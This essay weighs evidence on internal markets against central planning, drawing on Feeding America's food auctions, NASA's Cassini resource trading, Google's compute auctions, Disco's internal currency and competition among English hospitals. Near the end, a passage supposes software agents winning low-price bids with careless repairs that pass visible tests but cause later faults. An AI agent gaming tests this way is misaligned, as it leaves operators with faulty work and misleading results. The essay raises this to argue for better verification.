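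The other simulations show where the 105 tons came from. Offering each load to every food bank instead of ten added 17 tons. Auctioning the loads one by one added another 38, because each load went to the food bank that valued it most at that moment. Auctioning the day's loads together added the last 50, because managers could see everything on offer before deciding what to bid for. The last two estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 4 to 66 and 16 to 83 tons, so seeing all the loads together may not have mattered more than bidding.

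Feeding America could have shown food banks the whole list without running a market. It could have published the list every morning, asked each food bank to rank the loads, and assigned them centrally, with limits on how often each one could get its first choice. Altmann could not simulate a method that allocates loads together without bids, because the calculation was too difficult. The analysis therefore lacks the most useful comparison for deciding whether the charity needed prices.

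The model has other limits. It covers only the 90 food banks that won at least 50 loads, leaves out fresh produce and assumes that donations don't depend on how food is allocated. Its results for the queue are simulated from bids placed about ten years after Feeding America abandoned the queue. Still, Altmann and Prendergast used quite different methods, and both found a substantial gain.

Altmann's estimates cast doubt on the dollar figures. In the *Chicago Booth* essay, Prendergast explains how he converted shares into dollars for an earlier estimate. He compared the cost of driving an extra mile, about 80 cents, with how much less food banks bid for loads that were further away. According to Altmann, the difference in Prendergast's final paper is about 0.16 shares per mile, which would make a share worth $5. Altmann got a similar figure from winning bids alone. But after including losing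 bids and allowing for strategic bidding, Altmann's average was 39 shares per mile, which would make a share worth 2 cents. If the $115 million depends on the same conversion, it is very uncertain.

### The auctions twenty years later

The auctions were too slow for fresh produce. A load took at least a day to sell, and then a truck had to collect it and take it to a food bank, which still had to pass it on to a pantry. By 2015, Feeding America had decided to go back to allocating produce without prices, through a separate system that gives each load to whichever food bank can collect it fastest.

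The supply of other food also changed. Chicago Booth reports that discount stores began buying surplus that manufacturers used to donate, so the quality of donations fell and some of the wealthier food banks largely stopped bidding. Loads that food banks would take only at a negative price fell to 5% of the total by 2010 but made up 25% in 2014.

The auctions were still running twice a day in November 2025. That month, Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* described a morning's bidding by Daryle Bascom, chief operations officer of a food bank in Missouri. He won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares. He most wanted baby formula, because a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that usually provide it, but a food bank in New York bought the formula for 40,000 shares, more than Bascom had in his account.

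A food bank with more poor people in its area gets a larger budget, so New York may well have had more babies to feed. But a truckload is sold as a single item, and a food bank with a small account can lose it even if its shortage is worse. Bascom could have looked for neighbouring food banks to bid with him and share the load. From the price alone, Feeding America could not tell whether New York needed the formula more or had more shares to spend.

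## Reports from organisations: NASA, Google, Disco and the English health service

Prendergast could compare Feeding America's auctions with records from the queue they replaced. Most organisations that have run internal markets left less detailed records, often written by people who had designed the market or worked in it.

### Trading mass and money for a mission to Saturn

The Cassini mission, launched in October 1997, took 18 scientific instruments to Saturn. Each needed a share of the spacecraft's limited mass, electrical power and data rate, and of the project's money. In the mailing-list post *Re: JPL: Cassini Mission Status*, Robin Hanson (1999) recalled that mission managers usually hold back about 10% of such resources and give it out at the last minute to teams that can show how desperate they are. Cassini used an alternative, which Hanson managed while he was a graduate student.

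Matson (2010), in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*, wrote that when there is a central reserve, teams hide whatever they haven't used so that the manager can't take it back. A team that declares itself bankrupt early gets help, while one that struggles on may find the reserve empty. Matson, Cassini's project scientist, added that for about six of the instruments, practically all the world's experts worked on the instrument teams. The manager therefore had nobody impartial to ask. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994), in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, analysed the same difficulty while designing an exchange for the mission. The teams knew things that the managers needed to know and had reasons to misreport them.

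The Cassini project gave the instrument teams all their resources at the start, including a reserve of about 15%. It promised a place on the spacecraft to any instrument that arrived on time and within its allocation. A team that needed more of a resource had to trade for it on a computerised exchange. A broker helped to arrange chains of trades, in which one team might give mass to a second, which gave money to a third, which gave power to the first. Teams could also lend money they didn't need that year at interest. Three senior managers could veto any trade.

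In *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, Wessen and Porter (2013) reported that the instruments' costs stayed within 1% of the initial estimates and that their total mass fell by 7%. Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2011), in *Optimization of Space System Development Resources*, compared these results with earlier missions, and Kosmann and colleagues added more cases in a later paper with the same title:

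| Projects | Average cost growth | Average mass growth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight science missions of the 1980s | 121% | 24% |
| 26 sets of instruments, with experts reallocating resources | 74% | Not given |
| Cassini's instruments | 0.9% | −7% |
| Instruments on Cassini and Terra, the two missions that used trading | −1.6% | Not given |

The differences are large, but trading alone can't explain them. If one team sells two kilograms of its mass allocation to another for $200,000, the total mass and the total spending stay the same. Total costs stayed down because the teams built their instruments for roughly what they had been given. They had a strong reason to, since the project had no reserve left to rescue them. A manager could hand out fixed allocations and refuse all further requests without setting up a market. Trading probably made it easier to keep refusing, because a team in trouble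 could trade with other teams instead. To separate the effect of trading from the effect of refusing requests, NASA would have needed a similar mission with fixed allocations and no trading.

GAO's *Causes and Impacts of Cutbacks to NASA's Outer Solar System Exploration Missions* (1993), an independent review for Congress, describes many other changes NASA made when it restructured Cassini in 1992 to save money. Engineers replaced the planned spacecraft with a simpler one whose instruments were fixed to its body instead of mounted on movable platforms. Managers postponed $94 million of work until after the launch, including software for science operations, which may have kept some spending out of the development budget. They also moved related work groups closer together, tracked tasks weekly and used more fixed-price contracts. The plan that included the exchange was one of six new management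 procedures, and GAO considered it too early to judge any of them.

Measured growth also depends on the starting point. Suppose a team expects to spend 100 and receives 115, including its share of the reserve. If it spends 116, it has exceeded its allocation by 0.9% but its own estimate by 16%. If the figures for earlier missions started from estimates without reserves, the comparison is biased in Cassini's favour. Still, growth of 16% would be far below the average of 74%.

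Kosmann and colleagues found that the difference between the 26 conventional projects and the two that traded was statistically significant. But NASA didn't choose those two at random, and managers willing to try an exchange may also have been better at controlling costs. The evidence on Terra, an Earth-observing satellite, is especially thin. Wessen and Porter call its results "extremely positive" and cite a telephone conversation with the manager responsible for accommodating its instruments. Kosmann and colleagues also simulated 300 projects with trading, in which costs fell by an average of 3.4%. They had validated the simulation against Cassini's results, so it adds little independent evidence.

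Cost and mass also don't show how much risk the teams accepted. A team can save money by testing less, and the extra chance of failure won't appear in its accounts. NASA did set strict reliability requirements for every instrument. Guikema (2007), in *A proposal for including technical failure risk in market-based resource reallocation*, suggested going further by letting teams trade the risk of failure itself.

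### Auctions for Google's computing capacity

Google's engineering teams need processors, memory and disk space in the same computer cluster, but often don't mind which one. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which teams bought and sold long-term rights to these resources. Before the experiment, Google charged a fixed price for each resource, and some clusters were crowded while others had spare capacity.

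Each team received a budget in internal dollars. It could list several bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same mix of resources in any of three clusters, and state the most it would pay for one of them. It could also offer capacity for sale. A program then ran a clock auction, so called because the prices tick upwards like the hands of a clock:

1. The program sets a starting price for every resource in every cluster.
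2. For each buyer, it selects the cheapest bundle on the list, or nothing if even that bundle exceeds the buyer's limit.
3. It adds up the requests and raises the price of each resource for which demand exceeds supply.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no resource is short. All winners pay the same final price for each unit.

With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes. Because teams bid for whole bundles, none could end up with processors in one cluster and memory in another. But the auction still used a single price for each resource, so it couldn't always find the best allocation. In the earlier example of two machines, the clock would raise prices until the more valuable job, which needs both machines, dropped out. The other job would then take one machine and leave the second idle. Stokely and colleagues accept that their procedure balances supply and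 demand without trying to maximise value. It may also run forever if some teams make their purchases conditional on sales, though the researchers thought this unlikely in practice.

Google set starting prices to steer teams towards less-used clusters. It multiplied each resource's cost by a factor that rose with the share already in use, most steeply in nearly full clusters. Teams that could move therefore saw lower prices elsewhere before bidding began.

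After six auctions over several months, most successful purchases were in underused clusters, and most sales were in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their capacity in expensive clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. Moving an application can take a lot of engineering work, and the team that runs it can best judge how much. The prices let each team weigh this work against the cost of staying, without explaining it to a central planner.

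Bidders also became better at predicting prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and what it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. The share of trades that went through rose from 59% to 88%, then fell to 50%.

Stokely and colleagues report "significant improvements in overall utilization" but give no figures for how full the clusters were before and after. They also compare the auctions only with a uniform fixed price. Raising the fixed price in crowded clusters and lowering it in empty ones would probably have moved some of the same teams. They note that when few teams take part, their system turns into a list of different fixed prices. The experiment is good evidence that engineers respond to internal prices, but much weaker evidence that Google needed an auction to set them.

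The teams also profited by buying capacity in one auction and selling it in a later one. This can help if it moves capacity to where others will soon need it, but it can also leave capacity idle while a team waits for a better price. Google responded by redesigning its budgeting to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates.

Later accounts of large computing systems describe prices and planners more than auctions. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues explain that Google's teams buy quotas, and that central capacity planning shapes their price and availability in each data centre. Many teams bought more than they needed in case of future shortages, so Google oversold low-priority capacity to let other jobs use what was idle. In *RAS* (2021), Newell, Skarlatos and colleagues describe Facebook's planner, a program that repeatedly solves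 an optimisation problem to divide millions of servers among thousands of reservations. Neither account shows that the company tested its method against an auction and found the auction worse.

### Why so few computing markets lasted

Researchers had been proposing markets for computing resources for decades, but Lai (2005) observed in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* that few had gone into operation. Shneidman and colleagues blamed the work that markets require from users more than the details of auction design.

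A community first has to agree on what its market is for. A first-come, first-served queue lets people avoid arguing about whether large experiments matter more than small ones, or whether newcomers deserve help. A market's designer has to settle these questions when choosing the rules and handing out budgets. Users who only want a simple way to share machines don't need an auction built to maximise total value.

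Bidders then have to predict what they will need. A program's memory use can vary greatly with its input, and auctions often close hours or days before the work begins. A bidder who asks for too little wins an allocation too small to use, and one who asks for too much will probably lose to a rival who asks for less. Even a bidder who knows the right amount must decide how much to value it, and Shneidman and colleagues doubted that most researchers could say what four hours of processor time were worth a week before a conference deadline.

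They expected ease of use to decide whether people adopted a system, and thought designers had neglected the page where users enter bids. Google's experiment dealt with some of these problems. A team could enter its needs in terms of familiar services, such as Google's file storage, and the website converted them into processors, memory and disk. It also showed current prices before the team chose its limit.

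AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, ran auctions on two shared research networks and found that some users could not or would not wait to see whether they had won. The team added an option to buy immediately at a higher price, and a tax on savings to keep the artificial currency in circulation.

### Disco's internal currency

The Japanese company Disco makes machines that cut and grind silicon wafers for computer chips. According to Disco's *Individual Managerial Accounting System (Will Accounting)*, in 2003 its departments began to charge one another in an internal currency called Will. In 2011 the company extended the system to individual employees.

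BNN Bloomberg's *This Japanese company charges its staff US$100 an hour* (2019) reports that a sales team pays a factory team to make a machine, and the factory team pays engineers to design it. The head of each team divides its Will among its tasks, and the team's members bid for the tasks through an app. Employees also pay for desks and meeting rooms, and lose Will if they build up unnecessary stock or work late. They receive an ordinary base salary, but their Will affects their quarterly bonuses, which for top performers can rival a year's pay.

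The system also has central elements. Econlib, summarising a Financial Times report from May 2025, notes that Will balances determine only 40% of bonuses, that the personnel department controls all recruitment, and that the chief executive can create Will for special projects. By creating Will, he can support work that employees would otherwise find unprofitable, much as a planner would.

Disco claims that the system improves job satisfaction, speeds up decisions and raises productivity. Toshio Naito, who designed it, told Bloomberg that tasks without bids often turn out to be unnecessary. But employees might also not bid on a necessary task because it is unpleasant, or because its benefits will appear after bonuses have been paid. To learn which explanation is more common, Disco would need to track what happened when nobody did the work.

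BNN Bloomberg reports that the company's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, rose from 16% to 26% in the eight years after 2011. Worldwide chip sales also rose over this period, from about $300 billion in 2011 to about $470 billion in 2018, and growing sales can raise a manufacturer's margin even if its staff work exactly as before. For example, a company with sales of 100, fixed costs of 34 and other costs equal to half its sales has a margin of 16%. If its sales grow to 142 and nothing else changes, fixed costs take a smaller share of sales and the margin rises to 26%.

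This calculation shows that a boom could have produced an improvement as large as Disco's, but not that the boom caused all of it. Comparing Disco with another maker of similar machines, such as Tokyo Seimitsu, would help to remove the effect of demand, though the two companies also differ in other ways. The rise in margins is measured from 2011, when Disco's departments had already been using Will for eight years, so it can at most test the effect of extending Will to individuals, not the effect of the whole system.

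Some of the reported drawbacks concern work that is hard to price. Engineers left because they felt the system distracted them from research. Takashi Shimizu, who studies management systems at Waseda University, warned that a focus on quarterly profits can encourage short-term thinking. Naito said employees in Japan took about five years to adjust, and employees in the United States and China still hadn't fully accepted the system. The people who remain are likely to be those who suit it best, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how employees elsewhere would react.

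Disco's internal market includes even its publicity. The company's head of press told Bloomberg's reporters that he had spent Will on the meeting room and Naito's time, and would earn some back once their article appeared.

### Competition between English hospitals

The English health service offers better evidence, because economists could compare hospitals that faced strong competition with others that didn't. Until 1991, local health authorities both funded and ran hospitals. The government then separated the two roles by giving health authorities and some family doctors budgets to buy treatment and making hospitals win contracts from them. Patients still paid nothing. The hospitals were still part of one public health service, but each now had its own finances to protect.

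Buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times. They knew much less about how hospitals' death rates compared, because the government didn't publish them until 1999.

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compares hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, over the period from 1991 to 1999. Both groups worked under the same national rules, but a hospital without nearby rivals had little reason to fear losing its contracts. The government promoted competition in the first half of the decade and played it down later, which also allowed a comparison over time.

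Medical care was improving everywhere, so a simple comparison of death rates before and after 1991 would be misleading. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that deaths per 100 heart-attack patients fall from 20 to 17 in hospitals without rivals and from 20 to 18 in hospitals with rivals. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, competition caused one extra death per 100 patients.

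Propper and colleagues found that competition shortened waiting times and raised death rates after heart attacks. They concluded that hospitals facing competition had made visible improvements at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see. Heart-attack deaths are a useful test because ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't easily attract healthier ones. However, hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, and city hospitals may have changed differently from rural ones for other reasons. Policy changes over the decade make this less likely to explain the whole result, but don't rule it out.

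This can happen without any doctor choosing to let patients die. A manager who has to cut prices and shorten the waiting list for planned operations may move nurses and money away from other wards. The effects on waiting times appear in the next contract negotiations, but those on emergency care are spread over many patients and hard to distinguish from bad luck.

Price competition can cause the same damage among software agents. Suppose a careful repair to a program is worth 10 and costs 4, while a careless one is worth 6 and costs 2. Both pass the visible tests, but the careless repair will cause faults later. If the operator awards the job to the lowest bidder, the careless agent can win with a bid of 2. The organisation then gains 4 instead of 6. Adding bidders won't help unless the operator can tell the repairs apart, because it only puts more pressure on the careful agent to cut costs.

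A second-price auction wouldn't solve this problem either, because it gives agents a reason to report their costs truthfully but not to work carefully. An agent that fully shared the operator's goal would consider the later faults and decline to offer the careless repair. But an agent that training has rewarded only for passing visible tests may not consider those faults. An orchestrator that chose agents by their price and test results would have the same problem.

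Later reforms suggest that the form of competition matters. From 2006, patients in England could choose among hospitals, which received a fixed national price for each treatment and so could no longer compete on price. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found that competition under these rules reduced deaths from heart attacks (*Death by Market Power*, 2013). More information about hospitals' quality was also available by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to fixed prices alone. An operator can apply both changes by fixing what it pays for each kind of job and choosing among agents based on checks of their finished work.

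### The trials that nobody describes

A single case can prove that something is possible. On Cassini, instrument teams traded the spacecraft's resources and still delivered working instruments, and in Google's experiment an auction handled a hundred teams. Cases can also reveal behaviour missing from a theory, such as Google's teams buying capacity to resell. But they are a poor guide to how often a market improves on a planner, because organisations that try a market are more likely to describe it if it goes well.

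Suppose twenty companies try internal markets that make no difference to their results. Performance improves in ten of them for other reasons. If only those ten publish accounts, a reader will find ten successes and no failures, even if every account is accurate.

NASA's record includes some cases of a kind that usually goes unreported, in which a market was considered but not adopted. Wessen's *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems* mentions a 1991 market for time on the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, which never got approval to move beyond experiments. Wessen and Porter describe other managers who considered trading and decided against it, and projects that ended before they could try it. These cases show that Cassini and Terra were a small selection from a longer list of proposals, though not that the other markets would have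 failed.

The study of English hospitals is less prone to this bias, because the reform applied nationally and the researchers used records from hospitals whether or not competition had helped them. Operators of software agents could produce similar evidence more cheaply. Each week they could choose at random between bidding and an orchestrator, keeping the same agents throughout, and they could decide before starting which results to publish. They would also need to recheck some finished work later for faults that did not show up in the bids or the first tests.
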